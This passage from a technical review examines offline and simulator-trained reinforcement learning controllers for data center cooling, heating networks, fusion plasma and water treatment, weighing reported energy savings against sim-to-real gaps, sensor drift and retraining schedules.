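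*Look Beneath the Surface* (Cheng, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly standard methods can do with little data. The team cut benchmark datasets for simulated walking and running robots, mostly to 10,000 samples. On one walking task, where 100 is roughly an expert's score, the standard methods CQL and IQL scored 72.5 and 78.3 with the full million samples, but only 18.8 and 22.5 with 1 percent of them. The team's own method, TSRL, also dropped sharply, from 77.5 to 49.7, but still scored more than twice as high as either. In another experiment, the team removed all the fast walking from the data, and TSRL still learned to walk faster than any example left in the data.

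TSRL has an advantage because its assumptions about how physical systems behave make up for some of the missing data. The data center controller uses the same method and adds the layout of the room.

### Building the room's layout into the network

A network that takes in 100 readings and settings has to learn which cooling unit affects which sensor, and it can easily learn false connections from records that vary little. Zhan and colleagues instead represent the room as a graph, with one kind of node for the cooling units and another for the temperature and humidity sensors. Links join sensors that are close together, and join each sensor to the cooling units near it. The network passes information only along these links. A separate small network takes in the temperature of the incoming water and the servers' power use, which the cooling units can't control.

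The Google team had used the same idea in its 2018 linear model. The model predicted temperatures using only nearby units, and because the floor had a regular layout, one set of coefficients could serve many locations. Each record therefore helped fit the predictions for many locations at once.

### Running the prediction backward

The other assumption concerns time. The program first compresses the readings and settings into short internal descriptions, z_s for the state and z_a for the action. A forward model f predicts Δ, the change in the state over the next step. A reverse model g starts from the later state, z_s + Δ, and the same action, and predicts the change back. If both are right, their predictions cancel out, so training penalizes any remainder:

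ℓ_sym = ‖ Δ + g(z_s + Δ, z_a) ‖²

In an invented example with a single temperature, an aisle is at 24.0°C, and the forward model predicts that speeding up a fan will change it by −0.3°C, to 23.7°C. The reverse model starts from 23.7°C. If it predicts a change of +0.3°C, the two changes sum to a remainder of zero. If it predicts +0.1°C, the remainder is −0.2 and the penalty is its square, 0.04.

The training total includes four other terms. They measure how well the program reconstructs the original readings and settings from the compressed descriptions, how well f and g each match the changes in the records, and how well the program turns a predicted change back into a change in the readings.

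Cheng and colleagues call this time-reversal symmetry, after the principle that the laws of physics work the same way if time runs backward. Heat and friction don't follow that principle in everyday experience, and the team acknowledges that irreversible processes can break it. They therefore use a weaker version, in which the reverse model only has to recover the earlier state from the later one, given the action that actually led there. This is closer to a consistency check than to a law of thermodynamics.

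The check is useful because the two models have no particular reason to agree about actions that are far from anything in the records. A large remainder is therefore a warning sign. Zhan and colleagues include it when they train the policy, which maximizes

λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − ℓ_sym(s, π(s))

The first term rewards a high estimated value, the second keeps the chosen action near the recorded action a, and the last penalizes actions on which the forward and reverse models disagree. A larger λ lets the policy move further from the recorded actions. The last term replaces some of the usual pessimism about unfamiliar actions with a check on whether they are plausible.

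It wouldn't solve the pump puzzle, though, because a model that attributes the 30 kW to the pump and a model that attributes it to the load can both run backward without contradiction. Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem more simply, by calculating energy use from the settings instead of learning it from the records. Their reward uses the rule that fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, plus a smaller term for opening the valves, and it includes penalties for air that is too warm. The model then only has to learn from the records how the fans and valves affect temperatures. BCOOLER had the harder job of learning the power use of a whole chiller plant.

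*Generalization in offline RL* (2026) gives this approach some support from outside cooling. It argues that, in unfamiliar situations, building in structure such as symmetry matters more than the amount of pessimism. Its experiments use rotations by 90 degrees, a much cleaner symmetry than any found in a server room.

### What happened in the server rooms

The live experiments ran for more than 2,000 hours between January and December 2024. The operator let the program control 4 units per room at first, then 6, and finally all of them. PID controllers ran any units the program didn't control. The cold aisles stayed below the 25°C limit throughout.

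The team measured efficiency as the cooling units' energy use divided by the servers' energy use. In Room A this ratio was 4.42 and 4.32 percent on two days in May under PID control. In November, with the program controlling every unit, it was 3.40 percent, a reduction of 21 percent. In Room B it fell from about 6.0 to 4.85 percent, a reduction of 20 percent. Across all the comparisons, the reduction ranged from 14 to 21 percent.

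Those percentages cover only the air-cooling units in the room, whose power goes mainly into fans, and exclude the chillers and cooling towers that supply the cold water. Room A's units drew about 24 kW to cool some 550 kW of servers, so the saving there was 4 or 5 kW. The program also tended to slow the fans and open the water valves a little further, which could shift some of the work to the chillers. The team checked for this and found that the speed of the chilled water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water were about the same shortly before and after the program took over, but the check didn't include the chillers' power.

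The November figures are also compared with a baseline from May, which matched the servers' load but not the season. Two other tests make a real saving more believable. When the program took over all the units in each room, with the load steady, the ratio fell noticeably from one day to the next. In Room B, the program controlled four units for two weeks in June, followed by two weeks of PID control in July. The ratio was lower under the program at every level of server load, and the gap widened as the load rose. This design is weaker than BCOOLER's alternating days because the weather can change between the two periods, but two weeks is long enough to show that the program ran stably.

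### Comparisons on a small test room

The operator wouldn't allow rival methods into the production rooms, so the team built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. There they had 43,000 records, taken every two minutes over 61 days, and the program controlled only the target temperature of the air entering the unit. They made the task harder by lowering the cold aisle limit to 22°C.

Zhan and colleagues ran their method and six others for six hours each at each of three server loads. The others were a PID controller, Google's 2018 predictive controller, an actor-critic method designed for data centers, and three offline RL methods. The actor-critic method and CQL, one of the offline RL methods, saved energy but let the aisle get too warm. Zhan and colleagues' method never exceeded the temperature limit and was the most efficient of those that kept the room safe.

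They also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. Without the symmetry term, the policy saved less energy at both low and high load. Without the graph, predictions of Room B's future temperatures got worse, especially several steps ahead. The evidence for the graph is weaker than for the symmetry term because it shows only a better fit to the PID controllers' records, and the early BCOOLER networks fit their records well without learning anything about the settings. The graph is meant to coordinate eleven cooling units, so a test room with one unit couldn't show much about it.

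Six-hour runs are also noisy. When the team multiplied the temperature penalty by 5 and by 10, the efficiency ratio changed by up to 1.3 percentage points, in no consistent direction. They reasonably took this as a sign that the reward needs little tuning, but it also means that small differences between methods in the same test room are weak evidence that one method is better.

The test room's records covered a wider range of loads and settings than those of the production rooms, which made it an easier case for standard offline RL methods. How CQL or similar methods would perform on 20 months of monotonous PID records remains unknown. The team also notes that it tested only one data center and that penalties in a reward may not be enough to keep a room safe in unusual conditions.

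### Choosing a policy before anyone can try it

An engineer who trains several policies on old records still has to choose one to run on the plant. Zhan and colleagues tried several values of λ's scale factor and chose among the resulting policies by running offline tests and inspecting the recommended settings without applying them. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) argues for more formal off-policy evaluation, which estimates from existing records how well an untried policy would perform. Scarce records limit this method too, because it needs records of at least some actions similar to the new policy's.

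*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses past logs from a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, to choose settings for a learning program, such as how fast it should learn. It trains a model on the logs, uses the model to compare settings, and then runs the program with the best ones as it continues learning from live data. The program only predicts sensor readings and doesn't control the plant, so the study avoids the hardest part of the problem, predicting the effects of actions nobody has taken.

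### Offline RL on other industrial equipment

RL policies are rarely deployed in industrial process control, according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. In one case from the process engineering survey, researchers trained a temperature controller for a distillation column, a tower that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. They used records from when operators ran the column by hand, then adjusted the controller with live data. Manual operation may help, since people are less consistent than rules and so leave more varied records.

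In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) trained a controller using only recorded data from a fusion experiment. The data came from about 18,000 past runs of DIII-D, a machine in San Diego that confines hot plasma in a magnetic field. Each run contributed about four seconds of data at 20-millisecond steps, for a total of about 3.6 million steps across all runs. The controller was meant to control how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its center by adjusting particle beams, microwave heating and gas.

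The team compared 13 ways of learning from these data. The most accurate was also among the least pessimistic. The team trained 25 networks to predict the plasma's behavior, then let PPO, an ordinary online RL method, practice on them, drawing a different network for each practice run. PPO's tracking error was 29.5, against 80.8 for CQL and 84.6 for a method that penalizes uncertain predictions. But one pessimistic method came close, with an error of 32.1. It penalizes disagreement within an ensemble, as BCOOLER does, and was the best of the methods that learned directly from the records. The comparison also favored PPO, because the team scored every method on the same 25 networks that PPO had practiced on.

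On the real machine, the policy moved the rotation in the right direction when the target changed, but a steady gap remained between the rotation and its target. Tracking was much closer in simulation. Sonker and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the measurements. They trained on smooth profiles that physicists reconstruct after a run, but the live policy had to use noisier real-time estimates. They also tried training on the real-time estimates, but these were too noisy for the model to learn well.

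## Can a simulator supply the missing data?

The fusion controller was trained in a simulator made of neural networks fitted to past runs, so the training was unreliable wherever data were scarce. Engineers can avoid part of that problem by building a simulator from physical equations. Heat balances hold even in conditions the plant has never recorded, and a simulator based on them can model a building during a week of frost without endangering any equipment. It can also run much faster than real time.

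A controller trained in a simulator learns to run the simulator, which never matches the plant exactly. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the simulation-to-reality gap, or sim-to-real gap.

### Building and calibrating a simulator

Meta (2022) compared several kinds of model for its data centers. Computational fluid dynamics simulates a room's airflow in fine detail and can handle unbuilt designs, but it needs a lot of computing time. Models fitted to sensor records are fast and accurate in ordinary conditions but may fail outside them. Meta chose a "gray box" model, which falls between these two and is based on the balance of heat entering and leaving each room or row of servers. The engineers also had to re-create the control logic of the fans, dampers and water equipment.

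The equations contain numbers that nobody knows in advance. The cube law for fan power, for example, contains a constant that differs from one installation to the next. Calibration means choosing these numbers, θ, so that the simulator's predictions ŷ come as close as possible to the measurements y:

θ̂ = arg min Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷ(xᵢ, θ))²

Here xᵢ holds the weather, load and settings at moment i.

Calibration can't make up for a term missing from a model's equation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fan draws 40 kW times the cube of its speed, plus a constant 1 kW for its electronics, and that the model omits the constant. The fan measures 6 kW at half speed and 41 kW at full speed. The best fit to these measurements is about 41.1 kW times the cube of the speed, which is nearly right at full speed but 14 percent too low at half speed. At 30 percent speed, the model predicts 1.1 kW, while the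 fan draws 2.1 kW. A controller trained on this model will learn that very slow fans use less power than they do, and will tend to choose the speeds where the model is most wrong.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations*, treat unknown constants and missing terms in the equations as separate problems. Operating data can determine the constants. For omitted influences, such as sunlight through windows or the body heat of staff, they suggest training a network to predict the remaining error. Because the network learns from past records, its correction is presumably reliable only under conditions similar to those in the records.

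### Meta's airflow controller

Most of Meta's existing data centers cool their servers with outside air. The air enters on the upper floor, mixes with warm server exhaust if the weather is too cold, and passes through filters and a misting chamber that cools or humidifies it. Fans then push it down to the servers. The air has to stay between 65 and 85°F and between 13 and 80 percent relative humidity. Since those limits are fixed, Meta looked for savings in the amount of air. The old logic used simple, roughly linear rules to calculate an airflow setpoint from the server load, the temperature of the cold aisle in front of the servers, and the pressure difference between the cold aisle and the hot aisle behind them.

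The engineers tested the simulator on a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, when the outside temperature fell to −2°F and stayed below freezing for 10 days. They entered the conditions at midnight on February 7, then supplied only the outside air conditions, the server load and the setpoints for temperature and airflow over the next 15 days. The simulated temperature of the air reaching the servers differed from the measured temperature by 0.5°F on average. On 24 random dates in 2021, the average error was 1.3°F.

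The control loop holds the supply air near its setpoint in both the real building and the simulator, so a forecast that simply repeated the setpoint might also have done well on this test. The simulator's more impressive result was reproducing the commands to the dampers that mix hot and cold air, which ranged from 15 to 100 percent during the storm. Neither result covers fan energy or water use, which Meta's modeling team was still training the simulator to predict in 2022.

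To train the controller, a program starts from recorded conditions and tries many airflow settings in the simulator, which predicts the next state and the reward for each. The program then updates the policy network with the pairs of conditions and settings that earned the highest rewards. The simulator also supplies conditions that the data center has not yet encountered. Meta's program runs this search during training, whereas BCOOLER runs a similar one live. The controller aims to use less energy and water while either keeping the rise in cold aisle temperature below a threshold or keeping the cold aisle at a higher pressure than the hot aisle, which stops exhaust from flowing back to the servers.

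In 2021 Meta let this policy set the airflow directly in one of its data center regions. Over the next couple of years the supply fans used 20 percent less energy on average, water use fell by 4 percent, and temperatures stayed within specification. Fan power varies with the cube of airflow, so a 20 percent cut in power requires only about 7 percent less air. Water use falls because the misting chamber has less air to treat in hot or dry weather.

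Meta did not name the region or give the energy in kilowatt-hours, the variation around the averages, or the design of the comparison with the old rules. It plots the new airflow setpoint against the original one and notes that airflow savings convert easily into fan energy, which suggests that it may have calculated the saving from the difference between the two setpoints. If so, the figure could be too high. The old rules respond to cold aisle temperature and pressure, which both change when less air flows, so they might call for more air in a hall run by the new policy than they would if they were controlling the hall. The 20 percent also covers only the supply fans, and the fans inside the servers may have to work harder if the cold aisle gets warmer.

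Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) makes the general point that reported double-digit savings are not always comparable and may be of little use to operators in judging their own sites. Meta's wider use of the controller is better evidence that it works reliably. According to Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the company has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centers.

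### The Darmstadt heating network

Unlike Meta, the ETA Research Factory published a comparison of one learned controller in simulation and on the plant. Its engineers modeled the high-temperature heating network in Modelica, a language for describing physical systems, using a library that also represents the local control logic.

In *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, Lademann, Clement and colleagues compared an early version of their model with the real network over 24 hours, with the conventional rules controlling both. The model used 13.3 percent less electricity and 11.6 percent less gas than the factory. By the May 2026 study, Lademann and colleagues had reduced the errors to 6 percent for electricity and 5 percent for gas over two days. These are errors in totals, so an overestimate in the morning can cancel an underestimate in the afternoon.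 Several calibrated parameters also ended up at the edge of the range the engineers had allowed, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of remaining faults in the model or the measurements. The fitting procedure may have pushed those parameters to their limits to compensate for such faults.

The controller learned with PPO, the same online RL method that the fusion team used. Every three minutes it chose one of three options for each of four devices (the two combined heat and power units, the gas boiler and the active storage tank), which gives 81 combinations. Each practice run began with the tanks at random temperatures and lasted seven simulated days, to cover the daily and weekly cycles of prices and demand.

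The engineers then ran the rules and the learned controller for 90 simulated days and for three days each on the real network. During the live runs they kept the factory's operating mode, heat demand and electricity demand the same for both controllers, but they could not control how warm the tanks were at the start.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, live | RL, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
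| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Runtime, as a measure of wear (h, higher is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Sum of rewards (higher is better) | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation the learned controller cut costs by 18 percent and kept the water slightly closer to its target. On the plant it cost about 4 percent more than the rules, and the water fell 3.5 K short of the target, compared with 1.1 K under the rules. It was also less efficient, and did better only on CO₂ emissions, which were slightly lower. The network ran stably throughout.

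Both in simulation and on the plant, the controller used the storage tank constantly, switching often between charging and discharging, and never ran the second heat and power unit. Using the tank this way adds thermal inertia, which steadies the temperatures, but doesn't take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to the reward's weights, the discounting of future rewards and the lack of forecasts in the controller's inputs. Missing the price changes can't explain why the results reversed, because the controller missed them in simulation too and still beat the rules there.

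The researchers attribute the reversal to the simulator, whose dynamics did not fully carry over to the plant. They did not isolate which part of the model was at fault, but the tanks are a plausible cause. Hot water floats above cold water in a tank, and three temperature sensors per tank are too few to measure accurately how much heat it holds. A policy that constantly charges and discharges a tank depends heavily on how well the simulator represents those layers. If the real water mixes more than the simulated water, the top of the tank will be colder than it was in training. The early validation also ran the network under the old rules, and a model that tracks the plant under those rules may be much less accurate for a policy that uses the tank so differently.

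The same policy also seems to have encountered different conditions on the plant than in the simulator, since runtimes averaged 10.8 hours live and 4.4 hours in simulation.

The simulated and live results cover different days, so some of the difference between them does not come from the model. Even the old rules were 69.7 percent efficient in simulation and 74.7 percent live. Simulating the three live days from their measured starting temperatures would help separate the effect of the days from the model's errors. Three days is also a short test, and a difference of 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour could come partly from heat already in the tanks. The temperature shortfall was more than three times as large as under the old rules, which is harder to attribute to a cold start. Lademann and colleagues identify this shortfall as the cause of the much lower reward.

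The live runs come from a wider benchmarking study accepted by *Advances in Applied Energy*. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) released the study's data in April 2026 in *Supplementary Material*, with simulated and live results for RL, model predictive control and a market-based controller. Comparing these results could show whether the other two methods also perform worse in the factory than in simulation.

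### Screening policies in a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulator calibrated to one particular plant and updated with its data, so that it can follow the plant as equipment ages. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, propose using one as a filter between learned policies and a data center. Their platform, DCVerse, trains many policies in the twin with different algorithms and settings, and stores them in a library. When the plant needs a decision, policies from the library propose actions and the twin simulates the consequences. If a proposed action a would break a limit, the program replaces it with the nearest safe action:

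a_safe = arg min ‖a′ − a‖, over all safe actions a′

The program then selects the best candidate, and an operator can approve it, change it or fall back on a more cautious policy.

Zhang and colleagues used the building simulator EnergyPlus to build a twin of a real data center from its layout and the manufacturers' specifications. Calibration requires many runs, so they varied the settings in EnergyPlus, trained a faster substitute model on the results, and used it to calibrate the twin against historical measurements. The twin's average error was 0.5 percent for the temperature of the returning chilled water, 1.11 percent for chiller power, 2.89 percent for chilled water pump power and 1.86 percent for the total power of the cooling plant.

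Next they trained a set of policies in the twin and discarded those that learned poorly, used too much energy or broke a limit. The best policy that controlled only the air handlers in the server hall saved 3.08 percent of the cooling system's energy. A policy that also chose the chilled water temperature saved 4.09 percent. Both kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27°C and the humidity between 30 and 60 percent.

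Zhang and colleagues computed the savings and the compliance with limits inside the twin, although their abstract describes the case studies as being on a real-world data center cooling system. Their baseline was a conventional rule set that follows industry standards. In their discussion of limitations, they call for validation across large real data centers.

The reliability of the 4.09 percent saving depends on whether the twin's errors affect the rules and the policies equally. If the twin overestimates power by 2 percent in both cases, the error cancels and the percentage saving is correct. But the better policy consistently chose colder chilled water than the baseline, which makes the chillers work harder and lets the pumps move less water. The extra saving of about one percentage point is the small difference between those effects. The 1.86 percent error is an average over past operation,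 which may have included little running with such cold water.

Choosing the best of many policies adds another bias. If 20 policies are equally good, and the twin's error for each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 percent, the policy that looks best will look about 1.9 percent better than it is, on average. DCVerse's policies probably share many of the same errors, so the real bias may be smaller, but the only way to measure it is to run the chosen policy on the plant.

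Zhang and colleagues also make a mathematical case for building physics into the twin. They use a known bound for a cautious model, one that ends a simulated run with a penalty when it reaches unfamiliar conditions. If the model and the plant start from the same conditions, the return in the model can exceed the return on the plant by at most

2γR_max·α / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and α is the model's largest error, over all states and actions, in predicting the probabilities of what happens next. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that obeys physical laws will have a much smaller α, because those laws rule out impossible outcomes.

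The argument is sound about the direction of the effect but gives no useful guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the bound is 198 times R_max. If each reward lies between −R_max and R_max, the return lies between −100 and 100 times R_max, so a gap of 198 times R_max covers almost the whole range. α is also the largest error anywhere, so a low average error in calibration doesn't limit it. The formula does show why long horizons are hard to simulate. Its denominator is squared, so a horizon ten times longer allows a gap about a hundred times as large.

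### Is a simulator worth building?

Lademann and colleagues found that building and validating an accurate model took substantial effort, and undisclosed local control logic makes the work harder. Simulation can also be slow. A heating network combines valves that switch in an instant with tanks that warm over hours, and a program that solves all the equations together has to take small steps to follow the fast changes. Training needs a great many simulated days, and searching for good training settings multiplies that number. The computing time can also affect the controller's design. The Darmstadt team chose a three-minute interval between decisions partly to keep the simulation fast, but did not analyze whether that was short enough to capture all the important plant behavior.

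Small omissions from a simulator can also make a controller fail. In *Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance*, Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon (2025) report that controllers trained in ideal simulators of electricity grids fail on real networks, where batteries lose some of their energy and the sensors that measure their charge have noise and bias. They propose adapting the controller after training, without a detailed physical model of the real system.

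However, a simulator can supply emergencies, which are rare in the records of a well-run plant. Wang and colleagues point out that such cases are hard to collect from a data center in stable operation. An operator can't produce ten days of frost to test a controller, but Meta could rerun the Texas storm in its simulator as often as it liked. A new building has no records, and Meta gives quick deployment in newly commissioned data centers as a reason for using a simulator. Zhan and colleagues worked without one, but they had well over a year of records from each room.

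The cases suggest that a simulator is most useful when the plant is easy to model and many sites share the simulator's cost. Meta's policy sets only the airflow, in buildings that follow a common design, and a shortage of air soon affects the cold aisle temperature. The Darmstadt policy has to coordinate four devices through tanks whose contents can't be measured accurately, in a one-of-a-kind factory. The simulator there could still rule out policies that failed even under simplified conditions, but a live test was needed to determine whether the remaining policies saved money. The Darmstadt team now plans to investigate offline RL, to depend less on accurate simulation and make better use of the network's own data.

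Wang and colleagues argue that a physics-based model should adapt well to equipment upgrades, because the laws of heat and flow stay the same. Lademann and colleagues expect more work, because gradual wear, a new component or a different electricity tariff may each require engineers to adapt the simulator, retrain the controller and search again for good training settings.

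## What happens when the plant or its sensors change?

A controller's training records describe the plant as it was when they were logged. Since then, scale may have built up in a chiller, a technician may have recalibrated a thermometer, or an engineer may have edited the program that passes the controller's requests to the machines. Engineers call such changes non-stationarity. BCOOLER had to adapt to each change using fewer than 300 new records a day.

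### What changes, and how fast

Weather and load change by the hour, but a controller can measure both. A hot afternoon changes the inputs but not how the plant responds to them, so the main risk is that the afternoon is hotter than any in the records. Weather is harder to handle when it acts through things that no instrument measures. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a drinking-water plant fed by a river. In winter the river runs clear under ice, and in spring meltwater brings sediment and organic matter. The amount depends on how much snow has built up upstream and on erosion of the riverbed. The same dose of chemicals can therefore give different results on two days when the plant's readings look alike.

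Wear changes a plant more slowly. Luo and colleagues say that a chiller loses capacity and efficiency over months to years as minerals, biofilm, dust and corrosion foul its heat exchangers, and that cleaning restores the efficiency at once. The gradual loss may do little harm, because a controller only has to rank its options correctly. In the earlier invented example of tower fans, the best speed was 80 percent. If fouling made the chiller draw 10 percent more power at every fan speed, 80 percent would still be best. Full speed would become best only if the increase reached about 36 percent.

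Cleaning a chiller could cause more trouble for a controller that decides which chiller to run. Its records would still show the cleaned machine as inefficient, so it might keep choosing another one and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. The controller can guard against this by occasionally running machines it rates as inefficient.

Sensors drift too, and recalibration then shifts their readings suddenly. The BCOOLER team saw this by comparing thermometers. All the chillers feed one common pipe, so when only one chiller is running, the thermometer at its outlet should agree with the one in the pipe. The team plotted the two readings against each other and found that they often disagreed. At one site, the points jumped when someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors. Some difference can remain even with perfect calibration, because the two thermometers are in slightly different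 places.

The software beneath the controller also changes. Several times during the live tests, engineers modified the program that turned BCOOLER's requests into equipment commands. After such an edit, the same request can produce a different action, so older records may no longer show what that request does. Even without such edits, the equipment may not do what the controller requests. In the home heating and cooling trial reported in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Residential HVAC* (2025), the controller used the temperature of the returning air, while the thermostat that carried out its requests used its own coarser sensor. The thermostat often stopped the equipment early, so energy use fell below what the policy had predicted and the controller learned from biased records.

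Finally, *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) argues that putting a trained network into a control loop changes the behavior the network was trained to predict. It cites two earlier physical systems, one that compensated for disturbances and one that tracked phases of walking. Both worked in offline tests but got worse in use until they resumed learning. BCOOLER addresses this problem by retraining daily.

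### Two thermometers that disagree

BCOOLER learned to correct for a mismatch between sensors, a habit that can go out of date. Each chiller works toward its setpoint using a thermometer at its own outlet, but the 45°F upper limit on supply water applied to a separate master sensor. In some periods the chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the master sensor, so a 45°F setpoint produced water that the master sensor read as 43°F, colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to request 47°F, which brought the master reading to the 45°F limit and saved the chiller some work.

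Luo and colleagues don't report what happened to this habit after a recalibration. If a technician made the two sensors agree overnight, a request for 47°F would produce a reading of 47°F, and the controller would presumably overshoot the limit by 2°F until it relearned the relationship.

That could take a while, because BCOOLER trained on all its records so far, and one day adds only 288 records, about 3 percent of a month's total. For example, suppose the network starts with 10,000 old records and learns a single average offset between setpoint and supply temperature, while the controller ignores its safety margin and always requests the warmest water it predicts will be allowed.

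| Days since recalibration | New records as share of total | Setpoint requested (°F) | Overshoot of the 45°F limit (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 47.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3% | 46.9 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 17% | 46.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 46% | 46.1 | 1.1 |

A real network might adapt faster, for example if its inputs included both temperatures and it had learned to compare them. It could also adapt more slowly, because BCOOLER ran the plant only on alternate days. If the overshoot exceeded what the operators tolerated, the plant would fall back to its old rules. That would protect the building, but a controller that trains only on data from its own operation, as BCOOLER did at one stage, would then stop learning about the new calibration.

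Slow drift is much easier to follow. If a sensor drifts by 2°F over a year, this simple average over three months of training data lags by only about 0.25°F, so daily retraining suits gradual change. After a sudden change, one option is to train only on recent data, but a one-week window holds about 2,000 records from which to learn the effects of 12 settings. If someone has noted the date and size of a recalibration, it is better to correct the old readings by that amount and keep them.

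An error in the other direction would be harder to notice. If the chiller's thermometer had read 2°F too low, BCOOLER would have learned to request 43°F. After recalibration, it would have made the water colder than necessary. This would not have broken any upper temperature limit, so the only sign would have been wasted energy.

Whether the saving was real also depends on which thermometer was wrong, and Luo and colleagues don't say. If the chiller's read too high, the water was at 45°F and BCOOLER's adjustment was a true saving. If the master sensor read too low, the water was at 47°F and BCOOLER had learned to exploit a faulty instrument. The records would look the same in both cases. Retraining more often doesn't help, because it fits the controller more closely to whatever the sensor reads.

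### Checking the data

BCOOLER's engineers therefore checked the sensor readings as well as retraining the networks. Before the first test, they reviewed historical and current data with Trane and the facility manager and found gaps, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, and sensors stuck on one number. Some sensors also reported in different units from the limits set on their readings. Such a mismatch can disable a limit unnoticed. For example, if the limit is 45°F but the thermometer reports in Celsius, the alarm won't sound until the water passes 45°C (113°F).

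The team recalculated some bad values or inferred them from other readings, and dropped what it couldn't repair from the training set. It turned the list of faults into a checklist, which made the review at the second site much quicker. The checklist is one of the few parts of the work that clearly carried over from one plant to the next without new data.

During live control, automatic checks caught many of the same faults. If a reading was missing from the current five-minute window, the program looked back over a configurable period and used an earlier value. This is reasonable for a short gap, but over a longer one the filled value is no better than a stuck sensor's reading. Suppose the load reading drops out at 500 tons while the real load climbs to 700. The controller would keep choosing settings for 500 tons, and a small error in the predicted water temperature could grow into a violation.

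Other faults got past the checks. The team found some only by watching BCOOLER closely, or after the plant had already switched back to the old rules. Simple checks miss a 2°F calibration error, for example, because 43°F and 45°F are both plausible readings.

Catching such an error usually takes a second source of information about the same quantity. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a method that uses simultaneous readings from healthy sensors to predict what a suspect sensor should read, and notes that this requires redundant sensors. Many building zones have just one thermostat, but a chiller plant has thermometers that can be checked against each other. The single-chiller comparison could run automatically, with an alert whenever the average gap between the two thermometers moved by more than, say, 1°F. An alert would show that something had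 changed, but two thermometers alone aren't enough to identify which one is wrong.

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, 2026) builds redundancy into the controller. Each network in an ensemble receives a different random subset of the sensor readings, so a failed sensor affects only some of the networks. The controller combines their proposed actions, giving more weight to the confident networks, and after each step trains every network toward the combined action. In simulated control tasks, the method recovered close to its original performance after a sensor shift. Ensembles in which every network received all the sensor readings, a design closer to BCOOLER's, did not recover. The method still needs the remaining sensors to provide enough information, and a confident network can be wrong.

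### Learning without stopping

Daily retraining lies between a policy that never changes and one that updates after every reading. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue for continuous updating. They say a frozen policy gets worse until its performance falls below some threshold, someone retrains it, and the decline begins again. They demonstrate this on a simulated pendulum with a rusting joint, where the fixed policy fails as friction builds up and the continuously updated one keeps working.

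Behdin and colleagues' main commercial examples are a code-completion tool and Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders. Both get far more feedback than a plant. The code tool handles over 400 million requests a day, more than a million times the number of records BCOOLER gets daily. The researchers limit their argument to cases with a trustworthy reward signal, acknowledge that a degrading sensor can corrupt it, and recommend keeping a fallback policy ready. They accept that automatic retraining can count as continual learning if the system triggers it itself, so they disagree with BCOOLER's approach mainly on how often to update and who decides.

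Janjua and colleagues trained networks to predict individual sensor readings at a physical water plant, which has 480 sensors, each read once a second. In one experiment, they used data from November 2022 for training and tuning, then replayed the first week of December in order, as if live. The networks predicted the temperature of the incoming water and the pressure on the filter membrane roughly 1,000 seconds ahead. Both a frozen network and one that kept learning started the week far from the right values, but only the one that kept learning closed the gap and stayed close. The frozen network had done well when the team trained on only four days of data and tested on the next day.

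Those networks use temporal-difference learning, which is safer here than it would have been for BCOOLER because they choose no actions. But continual learning looks best on sensor prediction, because if a thermometer drifts, a good prediction of its reading should drift too. A controller that has to keep the actual water temperature within a limit shouldn't follow that drift.

Someone also has to choose how strongly each new reading changes the network. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* tested this on replayed data from the Drayton Valley pilot plant in Alberta, starting one week, one month and three months after training ended. Very small updates worked well after a week, but the smallest updates did worse at the later dates because the plant had moved further from its training data. A model built from old logs correctly indicated that some adaptation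 would be needed, but it didn't reproduce the specific changes in each period. A model built on a year of data simulated the incoming water temperature better than one built on a single week, but it simulated the water's cloudiness worse.

Martha White, who worked on both of these studies, co-founded RLCore. In June 2026 the company announced RLTune, a product that keeps learning while it runs a water plant. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, RLTune first trains on a year or two of the plant's records, and operators can override it at any time. The company claims that live deployments have improved chemical and energy use by 15 to 25 percent.

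RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* describes a program that in 2025 adjusted the dose of coagulant, a chemical that clumps particles together so that the filter can catch them. It reports that chemical costs fell 13 percent and average response time fell from 12 hours to 1. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* describes a 13 percent reduction in chemical use only as a possible gain.

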